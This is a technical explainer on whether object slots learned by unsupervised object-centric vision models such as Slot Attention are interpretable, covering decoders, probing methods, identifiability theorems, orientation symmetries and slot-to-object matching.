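# Are object representations learned without semantic labels interpretable? How to test what an object slot encodes

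## What an object slot is, and what it would mean to interpret one

Object-centric learning trains neural networks to represent an image or a video as a set of vectors, called slots, each meant to stand for one object. Most object-centric models learn from images alone, without semantic supervision, which means labels for named properties such as position, orientation, colour, shape or category. An encoder turns the image into slots, a decoder reconstructs the image (or a processed version of it) from the slots, and training reduces the reconstruction error.

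One hope behind the design is that people will find a set of object vectors easier to inspect than a single vector for the whole scene, though it is not obvious that they will. In *Reasoning About Physical Interactions with Object-Oriented Prediction and Planning*, Janner, Levine and colleagues (2018) built a model that predicts how toy blocks come to rest after one of them drops. They wrote that their encoder is "not supervised directly to predict semantically meaningful properties such as position or orientation". It turns each block into 256 numbers, and training adjusts those numbers only so that a physics network and a rendering network produce the right images. The predictions were good enough to plan block towers with, so the numbers must encode something about where the blocks are. The training procedure doesn't determine how they encode it, or whether they also encode orientation.

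### Slot Attention, step by step

Janner and colleagues gave their encoder the outline of each block. Most later models find the objects without being given outlines, usually with Slot Attention, a module introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). An ordinary image network first produces $N$ feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each location on a grid over the image. Slot Attention then sorts these features into $K$ slots $s_1, \dots, s_K$, each a vector of 64 numbers in the original experiments.

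The slots start as noise. The module draws every one of them from the same Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread are learned, so at the outset they differ only by chance. It then scores how well each feature $i$ fits each slot $j$, using learned linear maps $k$ and $q$ into a common space of dimension $D$:

$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{il}}}$$

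The second formula is a softmax over the slots, which turns the scores at each image location into positive shares of attention that add up to one. If there are two slots, and a feature on a red cube scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second, their shares are 0.88 and 0.12. A larger share for one slot leaves less for the others, and this competition pushes different slots towards different parts of the image. When Locatello and colleagues took the softmax over locations instead, as ordinary attention does, performance fell sharply.

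Each slot next takes an average of the features, weighted by its shares. A second normalisation makes the weights for each slot add up to one, so that a large object does not produce a larger update merely by covering more locations:

$$W_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} A_{lj}}, \qquad u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{ij}\, v(x_i)$$

where $v$ is another learned linear map. A gated recurrent unit, a small network that blends an old state with new input, combines the previous slot with $u_j$ to give the new slot, and an optional small network refines the result. The module then repeats the whole procedure, three times during training. In the pictures that Locatello and colleagues show, a slot still covers parts of several objects after the first round and has mostly settled on one by the second.

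All slots start from the same distribution and pass through the same weights, so their order is arbitrary. The red cube may land in slot 2 on one run and slot 5 on the next. Comparing slots with labelled objects therefore requires deciding which slot goes with which object, a step called matching. The shared weights also give the slots a common format, so one small predictor can extract information from all of them.

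Nothing in these steps refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues note that the module could also cluster colours or regions of the image, and that it relies on the training task to steer it towards objects. In their experiments it usually spread a plain background over all the slots, so even a slot that captured one object well also held a little information about the background. This leakage matters when a property can be predicted from a slot, because the property may not belong to the slot's object.

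### From slots back to an image

In the original model, the decoder handles each slot separately. It copies the slot to every cell of a small grid (8 by 8 for one common dataset), adds a code for the cell's position, and enlarges the grid through a stack of convolutional layers until it has the size of the image. The output for slot $j$ has three colour channels, forming a picture $y_j$, and a fourth channel that becomes a mask $m_j$ after a softmax across slots. The final image is the sum of the pictures, each weighted by its mask, and the loss is the squared error against the input:

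$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j \odot y_j, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

This type of decoder has no access to the image, so if it outputs a red patch in the right place, the slots must have supplied both the color and the position.

Training slots to reconstruct pixels works on simple rendered scenes but fails on photographs. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) suggests this is because a model can reduce its pixel error quickly by getting colour statistics right, without finding any objects. The paper's model, DINOSAUR, instead reconstructs features from DINO, a vision network trained on a large image collection without labels. These features tend to be similar across the whole of an object. One version of the decoder follows the pixel design and applies a small network to each slot at each image patch. The other is a Transformer that predicts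 the patches one after another from the slots and the previous patches. The Transformer doesn't produce masks, so researchers derive them from its attention weights.

What a slot learns to encode depends on what it is trained to reconstruct. If DINO features barely capture a detail, training a slot to reconstruct them does little to make it encode that detail. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) reports that its slots did worse at predicting three-dimensional bounding boxes than at predicting category or position, likely because the pretrained features lack fine geometric detail.

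Diffusion decoders return to images, by way of noise. In the version of Jiang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Slot Diffusion*, a pretrained network compresses the image to a smaller array $z_0$, and training mixes that array with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert \epsilon - \hat\epsilon(z_t, t, S) \rVert^2$$

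The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains at noise level $t$. The decoder has to predict the noise from the noisy array $z_t$ and the set of slots $S$, which it receives through attention layers. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. *SlotDiffusion* (2023) uses nearly the same design, but trains its image compressor on the target dataset alone. Both produce sharper images than the decoders they replace. They also complicate interpretation, because during training the decoder gets some information about the image from $z_t$ as well as from the slots. At low noise, the layout of the scene is still visible in $z_t$ and the slots add little, while at high noise the slots are almost the only source of information about the image.

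Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning* that whether a slot needs to store position depends on the decoder. They computed slots from one frame, shifted the frame, and had several decoders segment the shifted version using the old slots. Decoders that work from slots alone placed the object in its original position. A Transformer decoder with access to the shifted frame's features located it in its new position, and Sabri and colleagues conclude that slots trained with such a decoder are position-invariant.

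The test supports a narrower claim. A decoder that receives only slots must give the same output for the same slots, so it was certain to fail. The Transformer's success shows that it can work without a position stored in the slot, but not that the slot stores none. To test invariance itself, one would compute slots from both versions of the frame and compare them. Still, the underlying argument about incentives seems right. Training pushes a slot to hold what the decoder needs and cannot get elsewhere, though it does not stop the slot from holding more.

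### Scoring the masks

The usual first check on an object-centric model compares its masks with the true outlines of the objects. The standard score is the adjusted Rand index, or ARI. Take every pair of pixels that lie on objects. The predicted and the true segmentation agree on a pair if both put the two pixels in the same segment, or both put them in different ones. The share of pairs on which they agree is the Rand index, RI. Its value for a random segmentation depends on how many segments there are and how large they are, so the adjusted version subtracts what chance would give:

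$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\mathrm{RI} - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}{1 - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{RI}]}$$

A perfect match scores 1, random segmentations average 0, and negative values are possible. Papers often multiply the score by 100. On scenes of up to six simple solids, Slot Attention scored 98.8 in colour and 98.5 in greyscale, so it does not need colour to tell those objects apart. When Locatello and colleagues removed the learned maps and the recurrent update, leaving a form of k-means clustering, the score dropped to 75.5.

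These numbers are high, but they measure only how well the masks outline objects. The usual ARI leaves out background pixels, so it doesn't penalize a mask that spills well past the edge of its object into the background. (Mean best overlap, another common score, does.) More importantly, ARI doesn't use the contents of the slots. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, describe a failure that mask scores miss, which they call representation fragmentation, in which a model spreads the information about one object over several slots. They consider object discovery a poor proxy for how useful the slots are.

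### What supervision remains

"Unsupervised" in this literature means without labels for the objects' properties. The designers still put a good deal in.

Object slot models are given position information. Slot Attention treats its input as an unordered set, so it cannot use a feature's location unless the feature itself encodes it. Locatello and colleagues therefore add to each feature a code built from its distances to the four borders of the image. In a version of the model trained with property labels, removing this code clearly damaged the prediction of position but not of categorical properties. DINOSAUR adds no code at this stage only because its pretrained encoder already includes one. When someone later finds $x$ and $y$ in a slot, the model has kept coordinates it was given and tied them to an object, rather than learning them from pixels.

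Some models also receive the objects' outlines. Janner and colleagues used true segments in simulation and a colour filter on a real robot. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) lists recent models for prediction and control that take masks or object features from SAM, a general-purpose segmentation network. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) trains its slots with ground-truth masks because small cubes cover so few image patches that they often merged into the robot or the background in slots learned on DINOv2 features. A mask gives the encoder an object's position and outline but doesn't name the object, so these models still count as free of semantic labels.

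It is harder to say whether a model with pretrained parts learns without semantic labels. DINO was trained on images without labels, but Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned images, and captions often name colours and categories. SlotAdapt, the model in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025), uses a frozen Stable Diffusion as its decoder and trains small added attention layers that feed the slots into it. The slots are not trained on labels directly, but the gradients that train them pass through a network that learned from captions. It is therefore doubtful that the phrase "without semantic labels" applies to such models, and their results should be reported in a separate column.

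Finally, the researcher has to choose the number of slots, $K$. Locatello and colleagues found that a rough upper bound on the number of objects is good enough, and that extra slots do only slight harm on simple scenes. The choice matters more for photographs. According to Singh and colleagues, models for real scenes typically use seven slots because that works well on common tasks, although such scenes can contain dozens of objects. Some slots must then cover groups of objects, or some objects must be left out. If a slot covers a group, there may be no good answer to what colour it encodes.

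### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Suppose a picture shows a red cube left of centre, and the model represents it with a slot $s$ of 64 numbers. Calling this slot interpretable can mean at least four things, which papers do not always distinguish.

Saying that a slot encodes colour can mean that slots for red cubes differ from slots for blue cubes in a way that some function, however complicated, could detect. If the decoder sees only the slots, correctly reconstructing a red cube already shows that information about its colour is somewhere in the set of slots.

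Calling a slot interpretable can mean that a simple predictor can extract the object's colour from it. Suppose a cube is red when the slot's coordinates $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign and blue when their signs differ, with all four combinations of signs equally common. The slot fully determines the colour, but a linear predictor, which adds up the coordinates with fixed weights and applies a threshold, cannot recover it. A network with one hidden layer can. The standard tool for testing this is a probe, a small predictor that researchers train with labels on frozen slots. As Singh and colleagues point out, a probe's result depends on both what the slot contains and how easily that kind of probe can extract it. A linear probe's failure on this cube would therefore not show that the colour is missing.

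Or it can mean that the colour has its own coordinates, in which case the slot is disentangled. Let $c$ measure redness and $p$ horizontal position, and suppose the slot stores $s_1 = c + p$ and $s_2 = c - p$. A linear probe recovers the colour perfectly, as half of $s_1 + s_2$, but neither coordinate is the colour, and increasing $s_1$ alone both reddens the cube and moves it. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning* describes its slots as "disentangled" because a two-layer network can read properties from the whole slot. That network would do equally well on the mixed slot above, so the result is evidence only about whether the information is present and how easily it can be extracted. Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, are more careful and ask for useful information "not necessarily in a disentangled format",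 because disentanglement is hard to learn even for scenes with one object. Independent coordinates also need not match concepts that people can name. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of apples, which tend to be red. Rewarding statistical independence does not encourage a method to give "apple" and "red" a coordinate each.

*SlotDiffusion* treats a whole slot as one visual concept (its example is "red cube") and clusters slots into such concepts. People may well be able to name the clusters, but that would not show whether a slot encodes color separately from shape.

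The remaining meaning is that the model, or a system built on it, uses the colour. A physics module that predicts where the cube will fall has little need for its colour, so it could ignore a coordinate that encodes the colour perfectly. Establishing use requires changing the colour information in the slot and checking whether the output changes. Correct output is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a model can answer a question about an object correctly while drawing on the wrong slot, as in one of the cases that Singh and colleagues describe.

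These four claims can't be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest. A property with its own coordinate is easy to extract, and any property a probe can extract must be present. A property that is used must also be present, but it need not be easy to extract or have its own coordinate, because a large decoder can work with an encoding that no simple probe could extract and no person could read.

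### The test datasets and their labels

Testing any of this takes labels, even though training did not. Four families of images supply most of them.

| Dataset | Images | Labels for each object | Usual number of slots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR | Rendered scenes of 3 to 10 spheres, cylinders and cubes | Position, colour (8), shape (3), material (2), size (2) | 7 for scenes of up to six objects |
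| Multi-dSprites | 2 to 5 flat ellipses, squares and hearts, often on grey | Position, colour, shape, scale, orientation | 6 |
| MOVi-C and MOVi-E | Rendered videos of realistic scanned objects, 3 to 10 or 11 to 23 per scene | Category, position and 3D bounding box, among others | 11 and 24 |
| COCO | Photographs with at least two and often dozens of objects | Category, bounding box, mask | 7 |

COCO's images are more realistic than CLEVR's, but they have no per-object labels for colour, material or orientation, so work on photographs mostly tests category and location. *MetaSlot* (2025), for instance, has a small network predict each object's category and bounding box from its slot. Dittadi and colleagues note that in their synthetic datasets an object's properties are independent of one another. A probe therefore can't infer an object's colour from its shape. In photographs, a probe could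 get the colour right just by recognising a banana, because bananas are usually yellow.

Orientation, one of the two properties that Janner and colleagues named, gets the least attention. The solids in CLEVR vary in rotation, but Dittadi and colleagues do not include it in their labels for CLEVR. They also leave orientation out for Multi-dSprites, although the documentation of the collection, *multi object datasets*, lists it. There is good reason to be wary of orientation, because, as Janner and colleagues observe, an object's size is unambiguous but its orientation needs a reference pose that depends on the class of object. For example, if the red cube is turned a quarter of the way round its vertical axis, the image stays the same. No encoder could tell the two orientation labels apart, so a probe's failure to do so would not be evidence of a fault in the slot.

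## What mathematics says unsupervised training can guarantee

Training a model to reconstruct images from its slots favors slots that store each object's pose, meaning its position and orientation. Suppose two equally common images $x$ and $x'$ differ only in where a cube stands, and the encoder produces the same slots for both. A decoder that receives only those slots must output the same picture for both images. The average of the two images minimizes the expected squared error, but it still leaves an error of $\tfrac14\lVert x-x'\rVert^2$ on each.

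If the cube is a white patch of 100 pixels on a black background, and in the second image it has moved to a spot that doesn't overlap the first, the two images differ in 200 pixels and the error on each image is 50. A detail that appears in only four pixels adds just 1 to the error. In the model of Janner and colleagues, the renderer turns each object vector into a separate picture and a heatmap that sets how visible the picture is at each pixel. A block's placement must therefore come from that block's own vector.

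The same calculation shows that leaving out properties that barely change the training target adds little to the training loss. Sabri and colleagues consider it an advantage that a model reconstructing image features rather than pixels no longer uses capacity on fine texture, but this is a drawback for anyone hoping to find texture in the slots.

As the previous section noted, the pressure on a slot to encode a property also weakens when the decoder can get that property elsewhere, though the slot may still hold it. *iSEE* (2026), a method for following objects through long occlusions, splits each slot into appearance and position. The split made results worse when the image features carried position, and better when the features came from a network without a position code. In the first case, position probably kept entering the appearance part through the features.

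### Changing the coordinates without changing the image

Suppose, then, that the position is in the slot. It need not follow that one coordinate is $x$ and another is $y$. Let $D$ be the decoder and $A$ any invertible matrix. Replace every slot $s$ by $As$, and replace the decoder by a new one, $D'$, that first applies the inverse of $A$:

$$D'(As) = D(A^{-1}As) = D(s)$$

Every reconstruction is the same as before, and so is every loss computed from it.

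In two dimensions, let the slot be $s = (x, y)$ and let $A$ rotate it by 45 degrees:

$$s'_1 = \frac{x-y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad s'_2 = \frac{x+y}{\sqrt2}$$

A cube at $(3, 1)$ now has the slot $(1.41, 2.83)$. The new decoder recovers $x = (s'_1+s'_2)/\sqrt2 = 3$ and $y = (s'_2-s'_1)/\sqrt2 = 1$, and draws the same picture. A linear probe can recover $x$ by the same formula, so the rotation doesn't make it less accurate. But neither coordinate alone gives $x$ or $y$. Moving the cube one unit to the right changes both coordinates by 0.71, and raising $s'_1$ alone moves the cube along a diagonal, as happens in a trained model discussed below under decoding.

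The same argument applies to properties other than position. The previous section's slot, which stored colour plus position in one coordinate and colour minus position in the other, is the same construction up to a scale factor and a flip. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) states the argument for any invertible function, including nonlinear ones. For example, one could rotate each $(x, y)$ about the centre of the image by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The slot would still determine the position exactly, but no linear probe could recover $x$ exactly.

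A real decoder can apply $A^{-1}$ without an extra layer. The first layer of Slot Attention's decoder is linear, so its weights can absorb the matrix. If the matrix is a rotation, this doesn't even change a penalty on the squared size of the weights. The encoder is less symmetric, because the gates of its recurrent unit act on each coordinate separately. Training may therefore favour some axes over others in practice, but no term in the loss rewards axes that match $x$ and $y$.

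### The impossibility result

An obvious fix is to train for statistically independent coordinates as well as reconstruction. This seems to work in the example. If the cube is equally likely to be anywhere in a square, $x$ and $y$ are independent. The rotated pair fills a diamond, where knowing one coordinate narrows the range of the other, so it would fail a test for independence.

The repair fails in general. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) considered images that arise from a vector $z$ of two or more hidden properties with independent coordinates, so that its density is a product $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. They proved that there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, while every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate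 of $z$ almost everywhere.

One such function on the square converts $x$ and $y$, each between 0 and 1, to the values at those percentiles of a standard normal distribution. It then rotates the resulting pair by 45 degrees, which leaves the distribution of two independent standard normals unchanged, and converts the new values back to percentiles. For example, it maps $(0.9, 0.5)$ to $(0.82, 0.82)$. The new coordinates are again independent and uniform, but each depends on both $x$ and $y$.

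A generator that starts from $z$ and one that starts from $f(z)$ can therefore produce the same images with the same frequencies. A method trained only on images cannot distinguish the two generators, so any representation it learns must be entangled with respect to at least one of $z$ and $f(z)$.

The theorem covers independent properties, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. It also puts no limit on the generator, so it may not apply if the generator is restricted. They conclude that the task needs assumptions about the model, to single out some solutions, and about the data, so that those solutions match how the images arose. They don't conclude that it is hopeless in practice.

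They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with 50 random starts for each setting. The random start and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. These models represented each image as a single vector of ten numbers, without slots, so the numerical results do not apply to slot models, though the problem of choosing among models may well apply.

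*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* cites the impossibility result as its reason for adding a few labels. With labels for 1% of 70,000 CLEVR images, its slot model got size right 88% of the time and shape 71%, but colour only 22%. It needed labels for 15% of the images to get colour right 79% of the time. Some properties evidently need more supervision than others.

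### Guarantees from the structure of the decoder

The matrix trick works inside a slot because the decoder receives the whole slot and can undo the mixing. But a decoder that renders each slot separately generally cannot undo mixing between slots. Several theorems build on this observation to guarantee identifiability, meaning that the data and the model's assumptions determine the slots up to a stated set of harmless changes.

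Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues proved the first of these results in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023). They assume that a smooth function with a smooth inverse generates each image from $K$ groups of $M$ numbers, one group $z_k$ for each object. They put two further conditions on this function.

The first, compositionality, is that in any given scene each pixel depends on at most one object's numbers. The second, irreducibility, stops one group from covering two objects. It requires that, however an object's pixels are divided into two parts, the number of independent ways the whole can change (formally, the rank of its matrix of derivatives) is smaller than the sum of the numbers for the two parts. The left half of a cube described by $x$, $y$ and brightness can change in three independent ways, and so can the right half, but the whole cube can also change in only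 three, because the halves move and brighten together. If a group held three numbers for a cup and three for a spoon, the cup's pixels and the spoon's pixels could each change in three independent ways and together in six, which irreducibility forbids.

Now train an invertible encoder with a compositional decoder, giving each slot exactly $M$ numbers. Brady and colleagues proved that every learned slot $\hat z_j$ then satisfies

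$$\hat z_j = h_k(z_k)$$

for exactly one object $k$, where $h_k$ is smooth and invertible. They call this slot identifiability. The proof works by counting. A slot that covers parts of two objects lacks room for everything about both. Either the encoder loses some of the information, and is not invertible, or the information spills into another slot, and then two slots affect the same pixel.

The theorem does not assume that objects occur independently, so a cup may be more likely where there is a table. But $h_k$ can be any smooth invertible function, including the 45-degree rotation and the distance-dependent twist. The theorem guarantees that objects are separated, but it guarantees nothing about attributes within a slot, which the paper leaves to future work.

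### Scoring slot identifiability

Brady and colleagues measure violations of compositionality with a quantity they call compositional contrast. For a decoder $f$ with output $f_n$ at pixel $n$, it is

$$C(f, z) = \sum_n \sum_{k<j} \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_k} \right\rVert \left\lVert \frac{\partial f_n}{\partial z_j} \right\rVert$$

Each term is positive only if two slots affect the same pixel. A second measure, the slot identifiability score, is based on how well nonlinear predictors can recover each object's properties from each slot. A matching procedure pairs slots with objects. For each slot, the score takes $R^2$, the share of variance that a predictor explains, for the matched object and subtracts the highest $R^2$ for any other object. These differences are then averaged over slots. For example, a slot with an $R^2$ of 0.95 for its own object and at most 0.15 for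 any other object contributes 0.80. Because the predictors are nonlinear, the score can be high even if the slots' axes badly scramble the objects' properties.

In 180 small models trained on synthetic vectors, the score was high whenever the reconstruction error and the contrast were both low. Brady and colleagues then tested three existing kinds of model, including Slot Attention, on images of two to four flat shapes. The score again tended to rise as the reconstruction error and the contrast fell. However, the subtracted term was above zero for all three kinds of model, so their slots also held information about other objects.

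They suggest that the cause is spare capacity in the slots. Each slot had 16 numbers to represent a shape's five properties, whereas the theorem requires these counts to match. A slot can therefore also hold a second object's properties, and if the decoder doesn't use them, the masks still look clean. This mismatch is common in slot models, which is a reason to expect leakage in them too.

### Why a separate picture for each slot helps

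The additive decoders that Lachapelle and colleagues study make the mechanism easier to see. Such a decoder produces one picture from each slot and adds the pictures up. Take two balls with heights $z_1$ and $z_2$, so that the image is $f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2)$, and suppose the model learns the mixed codes $u = z_1 + z_2$ and $w = z_1 - z_2$. An additive decoder must write the image as a function of $u$ plus a function of $w$, which is possible only if the mixed second derivative is zero:

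$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial u\,\partial w}\left[f_1\!\left(\tfrac{u+w}{2}\right) + f_2\!\left(\tfrac{u-w}{2}\right)\right] = \tfrac14\left(f_1'' - f_2''\right) = 0$$

The two balls change different pixels, so the terms cannot cancel and both would have to vanish. Pixel values would then have to change linearly as a ball rises, but a pixel is dark, lights up as the ball passes, and goes dark again. This rules out the mixed codes. A linear generator would allow them, so the theorem assumes a "sufficiently nonlinear" one. It also assumes perfect reconstruction, a learned code of the same size as the true one, and a training set in which a continuous path connects any two scenes. The theorem again guarantees separation between objects, up to reordering and an invertible function within each slot. In Lachapelle and colleagues' example of two balls moving in a plane, the learned axes for each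 ball's position may differ from the true ones.

They tested this on small images of two balls, with ten random starts per setting. Their score measures how well each learned block predicts its matched ball, allowing for distortions within the block. A perfect score is 100.

| Scenes | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Balls move vertically only | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Balls move in two dimensions, independently | 92.2 | 53.9 |
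| Balls move in two dimensions, with dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reconstructed the images almost perfectly, so reconstruction quality would not have revealed the difference.

Standard slot decoders do not quite meet either paper's conditions. The softmax that produces the masks makes each pixel depend on all the slots, so the decoder is not additive. Reflections, translucent objects and the edges of overlapping objects break compositionality, and Lachapelle and colleagues removed images with overlaps from their two-dimensional test. Two identical objects make the generator non-invertible, because swapping them leaves the image unchanged. For Slot Attention on rendered scenes, the theorems are best read as an explanation of why separation tends to work, while the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

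A model that separates objects in its training images may fail to separate them in new combinations. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) considers training sets that show every state of each object but not every combination. It proves that an additive decoder still draws unseen combinations correctly if given the right slots, but the encoder may fail to produce those slots. The paper's remedy is to recombine slots from different images, decode the result, encode it again and penalise any change in the slots.

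### Why the argument stops at the edge of the slot

The same reasoning does not extend to the attributes of a single object, with one block of coordinates for colour and another for position. An additive decoder would have to draw a red cube on the left as the sum of one image that depends only on colour and another that depends only on position. This is impossible because colour and position are multiplied together in the pixel values. A patch of brightness $c$ at position $p$ contributes $c\,m(p)$ to a pixel, where $m$ describes the patch's outline.

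*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen et al., 2024) allows more interaction than the two earlier theorems. Its principle is that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts, with complexity measured by the order of the derivatives that vanish between concepts. The earlier theorems correspond to the two lowest orders. The paper proves the result for the next order, which admits some scenes where objects affect each other's appearance. In principle, concepts can be attributes as well as objects.

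Colour and position, however, don't fit the condition in pixel space. Differentiating $c\,m(p)$ once by $c$ and twice by $p$ gives $m''(p)$, which is not zero at the patch's edge, and taking higher derivatives doesn't help. The experiments in *Interaction Asymmetry* cover only objects, and its guarantee still allows any smooth invertible function within each concept. Recovering attributes from a slot requires further assumptions about the slot itself. *LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) makes such assumptions in a theorem for attribute blocks, discussed further below.

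### Guarantees from the distribution of the slots

Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, restrict the distribution of the slots instead of requiring an additive decoder. Their version of Slot Attention fits a mixture of Gaussians to each image's features, with one Gaussian per slot. The mixtures from all images in the dataset are combined into a larger mixture, which serves as the prior over slots. The decoder must be piecewise affine (built from flat pieces), as networks with the common LeakyReLU activation are, and it must satisfy a weak form of invertibility.

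Under these assumptions, two models that fit the same image distribution have slots that agree up to reordering and an affine map, which is a matrix plus a shift:

$$\hat s = sH + c$$

This guarantee is stronger than equivalence up to an arbitrary invertible function. It rules out the distance-dependent twist but still allows the 45-degree rotation. It also means that if a linear probe can extract a property from one model's slots, another linear probe can extract it from the other's. The theorem compares two trained models, and it links their slots to true positions or colours only if those also follow a mixture distribution and produce images through a function of the required kind.

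On synthetic two-dimensional data, five training runs recovered the same clusters, but rotated, shifted, skewed or flipped. To compare runs, Kori and colleagues match the slots, fit an affine map between them and average the correlations over coordinates. The synthetic runs scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. On CLEVR, the best version of their method with an additive decoder scored 0.66, compared with 0.56 for ordinary Slot Attention. With a Transformer decoder, their method scored 0.73. Real training runs thus agree much less than the theorem guarantees in the ideal case.

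### Why orientation is a special case

All these theorems assume that different hidden properties give different images. This is false for the orientation of a symmetric object, such as the turned cube discussed earlier. A square looks the same after each quarter turn, an ellipse after each half turn, and a disc after any turn.

The effect on a probe can be large. Suppose labels are spread evenly from 0 to 360 degrees and a slot records everything the image shows. For the square, four labels fit equally well, and the best guess under squared error is their average, which explains only 6% of the variance. The best guess explains 25% for the ellipse, which has two equivalent orientations, and 100% for a heart, which has no rotational symmetry. Equally good slots would therefore get very different scores. A fairer target for a shape with $n$ equivalent orientations is the pair $(\cos n\theta,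 \sin n\theta)$, which is the same for all of them, but this target depends on the shape.

Asymmetric objects still need the reference pose that Janner and colleagues mention, and someone has to choose it for each class. A model and a dataset might both measure a mug's angle from its handle, but the model might measure a shoe's angle from its heel while the dataset measures it from the toe. Adding a fixed offset for each class is an invertible change within the slot, so slot identifiability permits it. A linear probe trained on mugs and shoes together could then do badly, even if separate probes for each class would do well.

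Angles also wrap around. Turning an object from 359 degrees to 0 hardly changes the image, but a single coordinate storing the full angle would have to jump somewhere. A slot that varies smoothly with the image therefore needs at least two coordinates, such as the sine and the cosine. Brady and colleagues' first theorem assumes that each property ranges over an unbroken line, so it does not cover a full circle of orientations, even when the object has no symmetry.

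Painting a small dot on one face of a cube would remove the symmetry and make the cube's orientation well defined. But the dot might cover only four pixels, and by the calculation at the start of this section, ignoring it would increase a model's training loss very little.

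## Training a predictor on slots: the method and its pitfalls

Researchers usually use a probe to test whether the slots of a particular trained model hold an object's colour or position, because no theorem settles the question. Dittadi and colleagues train an object-centric model without labels, then freeze it so that its slots can't change. They run 10,000 images through the model, store the slots, and match them to the labelled objects. They then train the probe, a single small predictor with the same weights for every slot, to output an object's properties from its slot. They use a further 1,000 images to decide when to stop training, and score the probe on 2,000 images that neither it nor the object-centric model has seen.

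When a probe is trained, the slot model stays frozen. Locatello and colleagues also predicted object properties from slots on CLEVR, but in that experiment they trained the whole network on the labels. Good scores there show that a network can learn to encode properties in slots from labels, but are not evidence that it learns to do so from reconstruction.

### Losses and scores

For one slot and one object, the loss adds a squared error for each numerical property $a$ and a cross-entropy for each categorical property $c$:

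$$\ell = \sum_a (\hat y_a - y_a)^2 \;-\; \sum_c \log \hat p_c(y_c)$$

Here $\hat p_c(y_c)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct category. For a red cube, a probability of 0.9 on red gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The squared error depends on the units. If the labels give position in pixels, an error of ten pixels gives a squared error of 100, and a predictor trained on all the properties at once will learn little about colour. Rescaling the labels avoids this, as does training a separate network for each property, as in *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment*.

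The usual scores on held-out images are accuracy for categories and $R^2$ for numbers:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean label. If three cubes stand at 1, 2 and 3 and the predictor outputs 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the spread around the mean to 2, so $R^2$ is 0.75. Always outputting the mean scores 0, and anything worse than that is negative. Racah and Chandar (2020), in *Slot Contrastive Networks*, report an $R^2$ of −0.04 for one model on the Atari game Ms. Pacman. They suspect that the objects hardly moved in the frames they had collected. An error of two pixels gives a high $R^2$ when objects roam over the whole screen and a poor one when they stay put, so $R^2$ values from different datasets are hard to compare.

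### Matching slots to objects

Before any of this, each object needs a slot. The standard method fills a table with the cost of every possible pairing and picks the one-to-one assignment with the lowest total. Take two objects and two slots, with these costs:

| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red cube | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Blue ball | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Slot 1 is the best match for the cube, but assigning it to the cube leaves slot 2 for the ball, which gives a total of 1.0. The other assignment is better because its total is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. One can check both assignments when there are two objects, but six objects and seven slots allow 5,040. The Hungarian algorithm finds the assignment with the lowest total without trying them all. Leftover slots don't affect the score.

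The costs can be computed from the masks or from the predictions. In mask matching, a pair has a low cost if the slot's mask overlaps well with the object's true outline. *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference* (Greff, Lopez Kaufman et al., 2019) used masks to pair slots with objects and then trained a single-layer predictor. In loss matching, the cost is the prediction loss $\ell$, so a slot goes to the object that its predicted properties fit best.

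Loss matching and mask matching can produce completely different scores. Suppose one slot's mask covers the cube but its contents describe the ball, and the reverse is true of the other slot. Loss matching gives a perfect score, while mask matching counts every property that differs between the objects as wrong. If the question is whether an object's own slot encodes its colour, mask matching gives the right answer here. But it needs reliable masks, and some decoders supply only attention weights.

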